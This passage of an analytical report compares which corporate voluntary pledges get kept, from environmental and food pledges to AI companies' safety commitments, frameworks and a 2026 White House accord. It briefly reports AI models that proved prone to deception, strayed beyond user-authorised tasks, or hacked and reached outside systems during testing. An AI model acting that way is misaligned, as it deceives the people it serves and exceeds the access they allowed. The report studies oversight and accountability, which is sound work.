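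Its results on which companies follow through are more informative. Larger companies and those with better environmental records were more likely to adopt new practices after a promise. Companies that were short of resources or facing bad environmental publicity when they made the promise were less likely to. The result on resources fits the idea that cost determines whether companies follow through. The publicity result resembles what Short and Toffel found among American plants that signed up under an explicit threat of sanctions, since a company under attack has a reason to promise something quickly.

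### Who signs, and what that does to the numbers

Selection effects can distort all these comparisons. Suppose that 40 of 100 companies are already cutting pollution by 5 percent a year and the other 60 by 1 percent. A new pledge has no effect on what any of them do. Thirty of the faster companies sign it because they need to do little to meet it, and 10 of the slower ones sign too. The 40 signers are cutting pollution by an average of 4 percent a year and the 60 others by about 1.7 percent. Someone who simply compared the two groups would wrongly attribute the difference of 2.3 points a year to the pledge.

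The distortion can also make a useful pledge look useless if the companies with the worst problems are the ones that sign. Plants that sought ISO 14001 certificates were cleaner than average, but the chemical companies in Responsible Care were dirtier than the norm for their branch of the industry.

Researchers can even find opposite results for the same kind of pledge. The published version of *Firm Commitments*, by Bolton and Kacperczyk, reports that companies with climate commitments tend to have lower emissions than others. Bauer and colleagues found that the 8 percent of listed American companies with green pledges were larger and more polluting than the rest. Part of the reason may be that Bolton and Kacperczyk used databases that companies choose to join, whereas Bauer and his co-authors had a language model find pledges in news articles, and journalists write more about large polluters.

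Statistical corrections such as matching signers with similar companies and comparing changes over time help, but they can't account for a plan to improve that a manager made shortly before signing. Dietz and Hastreiter used both methods and still got the odd result that companies seemed to do worse on several basic climate-management practices after adopting net zero targets. They attribute this to other companies catching up on practices the adopters already had.

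Selection also affects comparisons between programmes. Tashman and colleagues found that strict programmes tend to draw highly visible and profitable companies. Much the same team later found that rigorous programmes do more for their members. Profitable companies may have been about to improve anyway, which could explain the later finding and is a reason to doubt that rigorous programmes cause better financial results.

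### Thirteen pledges and six features

None of these studies scores individual pledges on all six features, but the cases in the earlier sections allow a rough attempt. The table below defines each code. Anything short of "partial" counts as absent.

| Feature | Present | Partial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quantified target | Has a measure, a starting point or fixed standard, a scope and a date or cut-off | Has a number, but some of the rest is missing |
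| Third-party verification | An outsider measured the result | An outsider checked procedures, or published the companies' own figures |
| Low compliance cost | The earlier trend came close to the target, or the change was small | The cost fell on a minor part of the business, or a substitute existed |
| Market reward | Buyers or investors paid companies for keeping the pledge | Some buyers could see and reward compliance, or the government gave public recognition |
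| Competitor coverage | The pledge bound over 75 percent of the market it addressed | It bound 51 to 75 percent, or a wide share that nobody has measured |
| Regulatory backstop | The government was already using its powers | The threat was vague or slow, or applied only in some markets |

A pledge counts as kept if the group met its goal or, where each company made its own promise, if companies fulfilled more than half of the promises that had come due. It counts as abandoned if the signers dropped it, and as missed if they had not met the goal by the deadline.

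| Pledge | Target | Outside check | Low cost | Market reward | Coverage | Backstop | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cocoa, 2010 goal | Present | Present | Absent | Absent | Partial | Absent | Missed |
| Plastic packaging | Present | Partial | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partial | Missed |
| Responsible Care | Absent | Partial | Present | Absent | Partial | Partial | Untestable |
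| 33/50 | Present | Partial | Present | Partial | Partial | Partial | Kept |
| Calories | Present | Present | Present | Absent | Absent | Absent | Kept |
| Cage-free eggs | Present | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Kept |
| Broiler chickens, British restaurants | Present | Partial | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Abandoned |
| Soy | Present | Present | Present | Partial | Present | Absent | Abandoned |
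| Banks | Partial | Absent | Partial | Absent | Absent | Absent | Abandoned |
| PFOA | Present | Partial | Partial | Absent | Present | Present | Kept |
| Carmakers | Present | Present | Absent | Partial | Present | Partial | Missed |
| UK sugar in food | Present | Present | Absent | Absent | Partial | Partial | Missed |
| Growth-promoting antibiotics | Present | Present | Present | Absent | Present | Partial | Kept |

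Responsible Care is coded as having no outcome because its pollution code set no level that a company could fail to meet. The 33/50 pledge is coded as cheap because its members were already cutting fast enough before 1991 to halve their releases by 1995. It has a partial backstop because, as Coglianese and Nash note, the Environmental Protection Agency had announced plans to regulate most of the chemicals under the Clean Air Act. The cost of the PFOA pledge is coded as partial because PFOA was a processing aid for which companies could find substitutes. The soy codes describe the pact before the Mato Grosso tax law took effect.

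Companies kept five of these pledges and missed or abandoned seven, not counting Responsible Care. The next table shows how many pledges in each group had each feature at least partly, with the number that had it fully in brackets.

| Feature | Kept (of 5) | Missed or abandoned (of 7) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quantified target | 5 (5) | 7 (6) |
| Third-party verification | 5 (2) | 6 (4) |
| Low compliance cost | 5 (3) | 2 (1) |
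| Market reward | 2 (0) | 2 (0) |
| Competitor coverage | 4 (2) | 4 (2) |
| Regulatory backstop | 4 (1) | 3 (0) |

Low cost best separates the pledges companies kept from those they didn't. They kept none of the five expensive pledges and five of the other seven. Having a number or an outside check hardly separates the two groups, because nearly every pledge had both to some degree. The table can't show whether market reward matters, because none of the pledges had it in full.

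Cost and the backstop together seem to predict whether companies keep a pledge better than either does alone. Companies kept all four pledges that at least partially met both conditions, one of the six that met only one, and neither of the two that met none.

The soy pact fits the six features worst. It had a clear rule, independent monitoring, low cost and nearly full coverage, and the traders kept it for almost two decades before they left. The features don't account for a government that punishes companies for keeping a pledge. Companies met the calorie pledge even though it had no backstop, no market reward and many rivals outside it, because it asked so little of them. The carmakers had an exact target, official tests, nearly every competitor taking part and some threat of a law, and still missed the target by a wide margin.

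### What thirteen cases can't prove

The table includes only pledges that somebody wrote about, so it probably over-represents famous successes, famous failures and schemes that economists had data on. It leaves out thousands of small corporate promises that nobody checked, and judging by the vanished emissions targets, many of those probably failed.

The coding is also easy to bias, because whoever fills in such a table already knows whether companies kept each pledge. The cost codes are the most vulnerable. People tend to call a pledge expensive after companies have failed to keep it, which makes the link between cost and failure true by definition. The production costs for eggs and chicken come from separate studies, but the code for sugar in food rests partly on how little the companies achieved. A reader could also argue that a 95 percent cut in PFOA was expensive. If that one code changed,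 cost would no longer cleanly separate the kept pledges from the broken ones, and PFOA would become an expensive pledge that was kept because of a strong backstop.

The pattern could also be due to chance. If cost made no difference, all five expensive pledges would fall among the seven failures in about 2.7 percent of random arrangements (21 in 792). With six features to try, the chance that at least one would fit the outcomes this well is about 15 percent, if the features are independent.

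These factors are also related, which makes their effects hard to separate. The PFOA and antibiotics pledges both had wide coverage and a regulator behind them, probably because a regulator can more easily negotiate with eight companies or 26 than with thousands. We can't tell from those cases whether coverage or the regulator mattered more. Low cost and wide coverage may go together too, since more companies will sign a pledge that costs them little.

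### Ranking the features

The list below ranks features by how strong the evidence is that each helps companies keep a pledge. It combines the case table with the larger studies and the experiments in earlier sections.

| Rank | Feature | Best evidence for it | Main reason for doubt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Low compliance cost | The same companies kept egg pledges in the West and fell short in Asia | People often judge the cost after seeing the outcome |
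| 2 | Regulatory backstop | 34 percent of backed schemes did well, against 8 percent of the rest | Plants that signed under explicit threats followed through less |
| 3 | Third-party verification | Members of self-monitored programmes did worst | Auditors had no measurable effect on chemical plants' emissions or accidents |
| 4 | Competitor coverage | The soy pact, and the weak link between uptake and achievement | The carmakers failed with nearly full coverage |
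| 5 | Quantified target | Absolute climate targets did better than intensity targets | Six of the seven failed pledges had one |
| 6 | Market reward | Coffee labels raised sales in a randomised trial | The trial tested shoppers, not whether companies keep promises |

The top two factors, low cost and a backstop, are close. Low cost ranks first because the egg figures compare the same company across regions, though campaigners also press harder in the West. More studies support the backstop, but they overlap, and the largest lacks information on backstops for most of the schemes it covers.

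Verification could rank higher if it included only outsiders who measure results, because the audits with disappointing results examined management systems. Only a few cases support that narrower claim. Quantified targets rank near the bottom because companies break precise promises so often that a number clearly isn't enough by itself. Other features still depend on a quantified target, since an inspector or regulator can't act on a breach that nobody can define.

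The order would change if the question were which features give a pledge an additional effect. Low cost would then rank last, as the calorie pledge and perhaps 33/50 illustrate. Of the five kept pledges, the PFOA pledge required the largest change in what companies made, and it is the only one with a full regulatory backstop.

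## How AI companies have kept their safety pledges since 2023

AI companies made their first joint safety pledges in 2023, when no American federal law required them to test a model before releasing it. Three sets of pledges are now old enough to judge. The first is the eight commitments made to the White House in 2023, and the second is the commitments that companies signed around a 2024 summit in Seoul. The third is individual companies' safety frameworks, which state the dangerous capabilities each company tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

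### Eight commitments to the White House

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House's voluntary AI commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to attack their own models to find weaknesses (red-teaming), to share information about risks, to protect their model weights (the files that make up a trained model) and to reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to mark AI-made audio and images, publish what their models can and can't do, study risks to society, and work on problems such as cancer and climate change.

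None of the eight commitments set a numerical target or a deadline, and the White House set up no way to check whether companies kept them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores the companies on 30 yes-or-no questions based on the wording of the commitments. One question is whether a company empowers its trust and safety team. To pass, a company had to name such a team and publish evidence that the team had adequate resources or the authority to act.

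Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76 percent, and the whole group settled the rest. The average score was 52 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, and Apple scored lowest with 13.

| Commitment | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 92 percent |
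| Public reporting on models | 64 percent |
| Research on risks to society | 55 percent |
| Sharing information about risks | 53 percent |
| Red-teaming | 35 percent |
| Working on society's greatest challenges | 35 percent |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34 percent |
| Protecting model weights | 17 percent |

Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights. A table in the paper gives an average of 23 percent, which differs from the average in the text only because Palantir scores zero in the text and full marks in the table. This commitment ranks last whichever average is used.

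A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and a company has good reason not to describe how it protects its model weights. A company that took 20 of the 30 actions but published evidence of 10 would score 33 percent, while a company that took 12 and published evidence of them all would score 40 percent.

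The scores can also overstate how well companies kept their pledges. Eight of the 16 made no audio or image models but got full credit on the pledge to mark AI-made audio and images. Without those points, the average score would be about 49 percent. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company did something else that worked against it. Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents some abuse from being detected.

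The rubric can't show whether the commitments changed anything. The seven original signers averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for the September group. The researchers suspect the first group scored higher because its business practices already fitted the commitments better, which would be a selection effect.

Two releases in 2025, after the scoring ended, show how loosely companies could read the promise on public reporting. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published its first safety document for the model about three weeks later, explaining that the early release was experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a safety report and said that it wasn't a frontier model. OpenAI had some basis for this, because the July 2023 text covered only models more powerful than any then available, but the text left the company to decide which of its models counted.

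### Which Seoul signers published a framework

The commitments from May 2024 were more precise. According to the law firm Freshfields, each company agreed to publish a framework with thresholds beyond which it would consider a risk intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below them. The frameworks were due by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

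Sixteen companies signed at first and four joined later. METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists in *Frontier AI Safety Policies* which of the 20 had published a framework by December 2025. An asterisk marks the late joiners.

| Framework published | Companies |
| --- | --- |
| Before the Seoul summit | Anthropic (September 2023), OpenAI (December 2023), Google DeepMind (May 2024) |
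| Later in 2024 | Naver, Magic* |
| February 2025 | Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI (a draft) |
| By March 2025 | Nvidia* |
| Something narrower | IBM (a summary of existing practices), Samsung (on-device AI only) |
| Not by December 2025 | 01.AI*, Inflection AI, MiniMax*, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

Ten of the original 16 signatories met the deadline, if xAI's draft counts. Three of the ten already had a framework when they signed, so they did not have to do anything extra to meet it. The deadline probably prompted the six that published in February 2025, since all six published within days of the Paris summit.

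xAI's draft covered only future models, and the company said it would publish a revised version within three months. It took about six. Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework in mid-2026.

The pledge covered what the frameworks had to contain as well as their publication. Of the 12 frameworks compared in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), nine had capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight set conditions for halting development. Among the original 16 signers, only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft had all three.

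Ten months earlier, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had similarly found that most signers, including Meta and xAI, had failed to meet every part of the promise, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025).

### Four companies loosen their promise to stop

By the middle of 2026, four of those six companies had changed their promise to stop, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). For this edition, seven outside experts graded nine AI companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C and Meta a D+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

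These grades measure how good a company's safety practices are, not whether it kept its pledges. Anthropic came first even though the reviewers criticised its retreat more sharply than any other company's. Companies without a framework gained a little credit for having signed safety commitments.

The reviewers said Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a dangerous threshold. In 2025 OpenAI revised its framework so that it may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. Meta's 2025 framework said the company would stop development if it couldn't reduce a critical risk, but the reviewers judged that it had since backed away from this pledge. They concluded that Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework.

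The Future of Life Institute is not a neutral judge, since it campaigns for AI regulation and a ban on superintelligence, and two of the seven reviewers founded advocacy groups. The reviewers also decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies report about themselves.

Those weaknesses affect the grades more than they affect the finding about pauses, because that finding rests largely on published policies that anyone can compare. Anthropic has confirmed its own change, and OpenAI's new clause is in its framework.

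Few companies have publicly responded to the July findings. Mistral objected in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the index penalises companies that release their model weights and let customers add their own safeguards.

Other companies had responded to the previous edition, in December 2025. Google DeepMind said it would keep improving safety "at pace with capabilities", while xAI sent what looked like an automated reply, "Legacy media lies", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). OpenAI said it shares its frameworks and evaluations and keeps strengthening its protections, The American Bazaar reported. These replies came before the July finding on pauses.

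By June 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had all said they would support slowing or pausing AI development under the right conditions. A pause would start only if several leading companies, including some in both the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms they could verify. As with the treaty clauses described earlier, no company has to act until the others agree.

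### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause alone

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, in steps called AI Safety Levels. Its central promise, as quoted by PC Gamer, was that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safeguards fell behind.

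Anthropic acted on part of this policy in May 2025, when it applied the third level of safeguards, ASL-3, to a new model. These safeguards include filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic wasn't certain that the model had crossed the threshold for ASL-3, but applied them as a precaution. Eight days earlier, however, it had revised the policy so that ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the weights.

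On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which dropped the unilateral commitment to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons:

- It had found the thresholds much harder to apply than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which ruled out a strong case that the risk was low but didn't prove that it was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were out by the time they finished.
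- Governments had moved slowly, and policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth.
- One company might be unable to meet the highest safeguards by itself. The research organisation RAND had judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Anthropic said it could have made compliance easy by defining the higher levels loosely, but that this would have undermined the policy's intent. It also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider, according to Firstpost. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

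Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It replaces some hard commitments with a published roadmap of goals, and Anthropic promises to grade its own progress toward them. The company will also publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. At the time of the change, none of its models required that review.

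The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken a promise, and that some had concluded AI companies' safety commitments were worthless. One reviewer for the July index said that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, blames the system more than the people, arguing that a company that writes its own rules and judges its own compliance will feel competitive pressure to loosen those rules.

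Anthropic's reasons explain why pausing alone would hurt the company, but they don't show that it kept its word. It could have foreseen competition and slow government action in 2023, and a promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company. Anthropic had already allowed for an exception in October 2024, when it stated in a footnote to its policy that it might lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent ones.

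The strongest argument for the policy change is that if Anthropic paused alone, less careful companies could take the lead, and the pause might make nobody safer. The same argument applies to almost any pledge that binds one company in a competitive industry.

The new reports give outsiders more information about the company's models than the old policy did, but they leave fewer firm promises to check them against. Anthropic has also kept revising the policy. By the end of May 2026 it had issued versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, according to its own list.

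### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

OpenAI made its best-known safety pledge in July 2023, when it announced a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The team was led by OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. OpenAI promised the work 20 percent of the computing power it had "secured to date", spread over four years.

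Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with him that the company had a lot more to do on safety. Later that month Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to 20 percent and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

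OpenAI's promise was smaller than many readers assumed, because it covered 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023 and did not grow as the company added chips. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by then and added another 1,500 over the next four years, the team's share would still be 20 units, or 1.25 percent of the total.

OpenAI never published the baseline or how much computing power the team used, so outsiders couldn't have checked the promise even if OpenAI had kept it. The four years don't end until July 2027, and OpenAI may since have used that much on similar research in other teams. But the pledge was part of setting up a particular team, which lasted less than a year.

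### OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at the company, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model was more prone to deception and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

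This is the clearest known case of a leading AI company holding back a finished model because of safety tests. It follows the general promise in OpenAI's framework not to release a model until the company has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. The decision is harder to match to a specific promise, because METR's December 2025 comparison lists the risks covered by the framework as biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, with no separate category for deception. OpenAI may therefore have gone beyond its published pledge.

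OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold the model back. Customers who let an AI system send emails or edit code don't want one that deceives them or strays from its task. The delay was also short, about a month from the planned date to the replacement's release. The decision is good evidence that OpenAI's tests can stop a release, but weaker evidence that the company would accept a long and expensive pause.

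### Sorting the pledges

The table uses the strict definition of follow-through. The White House commitments had no dates, so for them "disappeared" means companies never reported what they did.

| Pledge | Result | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White House: report what models can do | Kept | All 16 companies published something, though some reports after 2024 were late or absent |
| White House: protect model weights | Disappeared at most companies | At least 10 of the 16 published no evidence |
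| Seoul: publish a framework by February 2025 | Kept by 10 of the first 16 signers, missed by 6 | IBM and Samsung count as missed because their documents were narrower |
| xAI: revise its draft within three months | Missed | The revision came about three months late |
| Anthropic: add safeguards as models become more dangerous | Kept in May 2025 | It had narrowed the security standard eight days earlier |
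| Anthropic: pause alone if safeguards fall behind | Weakened | Version 3.0 removed the commitment |
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta: pause at dangerous thresholds | Weakened | The index reviewers' reading of the revised frameworks |
| OpenAI: 20 percent of computing power for Superalignment | Missed | Press reports, and the end of the team |
| OpenAI: hold back models that aren't safe enough | Kept in September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Astra |

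The pledges that companies kept mostly required them to publish a document or add a safeguard they could afford. Anthropic says it put ASL-3 in place "at reasonable costs". The pledges they weakened could have forced them to stop for an unknown time while rivals carried on. This fits the earlier finding that low cost best distinguishes kept pledges from broken ones, although nine rows chosen partly because they made news aren't enough to confirm it.

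Companies weakened four pause pledges before anyone could see whether they would keep them, so a count of broken promises would not include these changes. Anthropic says it rewrote its policy before its models reached the higher levels, and no company has announced that a model crossed a threshold that would have required a pause.

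## Which of the six features current AI safety commitments have

AI companies signed new joint promises while loosening their own promises to pause. In September 2026 six of them signed a safety accord at the White House, and in December several backed principles that King Charles III had asked for. They still have their individual safety frameworks, and most large American developers have signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. None of these commitments has all six features in full.

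### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the accord with six technology executives: Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Elon Musk of xAI, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sundar Pichai of Google. Trump calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but the document is titled the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, where "frontier" refers to the most capable AI models.

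webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces much of the text. Each company agreed to set up four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor what a model can do, and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
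- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

Most of these commitments are about procedures. The main promise about an outcome is in the first layer, where companies agreed to ensure that their models don't hack or access technical systems "in unintended ways". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed that models had reached outside systems during testing. The promise allows no exceptions, so a single new case would break it, but outsiders have so far depended largely on the companies or the victims to report such cases.

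The accord sets no level of danger at which a company must stop training or withhold a model. A company only has to fix the problems its teams and auditors find.

Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce the accord. Trump called it "morally binding". The signers wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time, but set no date or condition for doing so.

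On 3 December the companies met members of the administration's AI task force and agreed on deadlines. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House statement.

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
| --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
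| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls, and "aim to" hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

Companies must hire auditors a month before the standards are due, so an auditor could start work before knowing which standards to apply. The controls are supposed to cover "critical areas", but according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese summary of Semafor's reporting, nobody has fully defined those areas. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed a deadline.

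### The Dumfries House Principles

The King's principles are much less demanding. He invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland in September, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British organisation that hosts discussions between Britain and the United States, ran the talks that followed. The foundation announced the resulting principles at Buckingham Palace on 4 December (Ditchley Foundation, *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia are among the backers.

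The ten principles include building AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design", sharing its benefits fairly, and keeping humans responsible for the decisions with the greatest consequences, according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026). Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) notes that the principles are voluntary and carry no penalties, though critics could later cite them against the companies. It would be hard for critics to do this with much force, because a promise to be honest by design, like Responsible Care's promise of "ongoing reduction", doesn't define a breach.

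### Numbers and dates

The accord's only numbers are deadlines for setting up teams and hiring auditors. By 1 February, anyone should be able to check whether a company has hired an auditor, provided the company names the firm, but that won't show whether its models are any safer.

Anthropic's policy has the same kind of number, an interval of three to six months between risk reports. The company describes the safety goals on its roadmap as public goals "rather than … hard commitments".

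OpenAI's April 2025 framework comes closer to a number for danger itself. It defines a "critical" level of AI self-improvement partly by whether a model lets OpenAI make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months. This definition has a measure and a baseline. But OpenAI does the measuring, and by the time it had several months of data, it would already have been past the speed threshold for that long.

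Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework set a threshold for cyberattacks at a tenfold cut in the attacker's costs. The September 2025 version replaced this with "additional expected harm at severe scale". The new threshold may describe the danger better, since a tenfold saving on a trivial attack hardly matters, but outsiders can't test whether a model meets it.

The EU code, which the European Commission published in July 2025, has the most exact numbers, which are deadlines for reporting incidents. A signer must tell the Commission's AI Office within two days if its model seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model's weights, and within ten days of a death. Each company still chooses its own levels of acceptable risk.

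### Who picks the auditor

Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor, as chemical companies in Responsible Care did. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that all six companies accepted the December deadline. The auditor's findings go to the board committee, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish them. The auditor checks whether the controls are "operating as intended", the kind of audit that had no measurable effect on chemical plants' emissions.

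The accord's second layer is an internal team that companies are asked to "empower". The accord gives this team no power to block a release, so executives can overrule it even when it does its job well. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

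The companies' own frameworks give them more discretion. Anthropic picks the outside experts who sometimes review its risk reports, and promises they will have no major conflicts of interest and will see the report with few or no cuts. OpenAI works with outside testers if it decides a model needs deeper testing and suitable testers are available. Google has let outside groups, including the UK's AI Security Institute, test some of its Gemini models before release.

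The EU code is stricter. Signers must have qualified "independent external evaluators" test their riskiest models, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or the company has searched and found no suitable evaluator. The company still picks the evaluator, but it must give its full risk report to the AI Office, which it doesn't pick. The public gets a summary only where that helps to reduce the risk.

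A proposed standards body could take the choice of tester away from the company. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed creating one to test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had suggested the idea in July, with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as a model. FINRA is a private body funded by American stockbrokers, but nearly every broker that deals with the public must belong to it by law. A federal agency supervises it, and it can fine or expel members. An industry-funded AI body without FINRA's powers would look more like a trade association.

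Musk has suggested that companies test each other's models instead. Rivals would know where to look for faults and have a reason to find them. But they would also see each other's unreleased products, which could lead to the kind of competition-law trouble that ended the soy audits in Brazil.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" by themselves. Bogen wants agreed ways to measure safety, a channel for reporting failed tests to people outside the company, and a duty to fix what the testers find. The accord has something like the duty to fix problems, but nobody outside the company can check whether it has worked.

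### What the promises cost

The accord is cheap to follow. An audit contract, a team and a board committee might cost a large AI company a few tens of millions of dollars a year. That figure is a guess, but it would have to be a hundred times too low to matter to any of the six companies. The Dumfries principles cost nothing so far, because nobody has worked out what they require.

AI safety commitments cost companies money when they lead to delays. OpenAI put off a release by about a month when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The company wanted the time to improve security and alignment, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic has also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against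 misuse improve.

If the next model would bring in an extra $10 billion a year, a six-week delay would cost about $1.2 billion in sales, and more if customers moved to a rival. Anthropic accepted roughly that kind of cost when no rule required it to, which is better evidence of good faith than another document would be.

The training delay is weak evidence about a long pause, because Amodei chose its start date and length, and smaller-scale research continues. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. If that is right, the delay barely slows progress toward those capabilities, though it may still give Anthropic useful time to fix its security.

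### Whether anyone pays for safety

The best evidence that customers reward an AI company's principles comes from a dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department. In February 2026 the department demanded that Anthropic lift its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and it lost a very large customer when Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. But the refusal also won it customers, and within days Claude was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store.

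Those buyers could see what Anthropic had refused to do, but not whether it has good safeguards against the theft of a model's weights. For that, they have no equivalent of the Fair Trade label to look for.

It is harder to tell how investors view safety. Anthropic's share prospectus warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", Basu reports, and investors still valued the company at about $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading in November. Anthropic had the best safety grade in the industry, but nine months earlier it had dropped its promise to pause. We can't tell from the price whether investors liked the grade, forgave the dropped promise, or ignored both and looked at sales. Altman has said that OpenAI will delay its own share sale until it can "make confident safety decisions", which suggests he thinks public shareholders would make such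 decisions harder.

Governments could reward companies for meeting a standard by buying only from those that do. OpenAI has proposed a federal framework that includes such a rule. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the proposal "reads as a list of obligations but is really a sequence with unstated prerequisites". The proposal's purchasing rule, audits and comparable reports all depend on groundwork that nobody has yet done. The accord has the same problem, since its auditors are due before their standards.

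### Who hasn't signed

The accord binds the six companies that make the strongest American models. Amazon, Microsoft and Apple, which all signed the White House commitments of 2023, are not part of it, and neither is any European or Chinese developer.

The absence of Chinese companies from the accord matters most, because they make the best open-weight models and are only some months behind the leading companies. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed their own safety commitments through an industry alliance, promising testing and transparency. But neither those commitments nor the accord binds both American and Chinese companies.

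The EU code had 26 signers when the Commission published its first list in August 2025, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. None was a Chinese company. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Gaps like these matter because some frameworks depend on what rivals do. OpenAI's framework states that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI must confirm that the risk has really changed, publicly admit that it is adjusting, and judge that the change won't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

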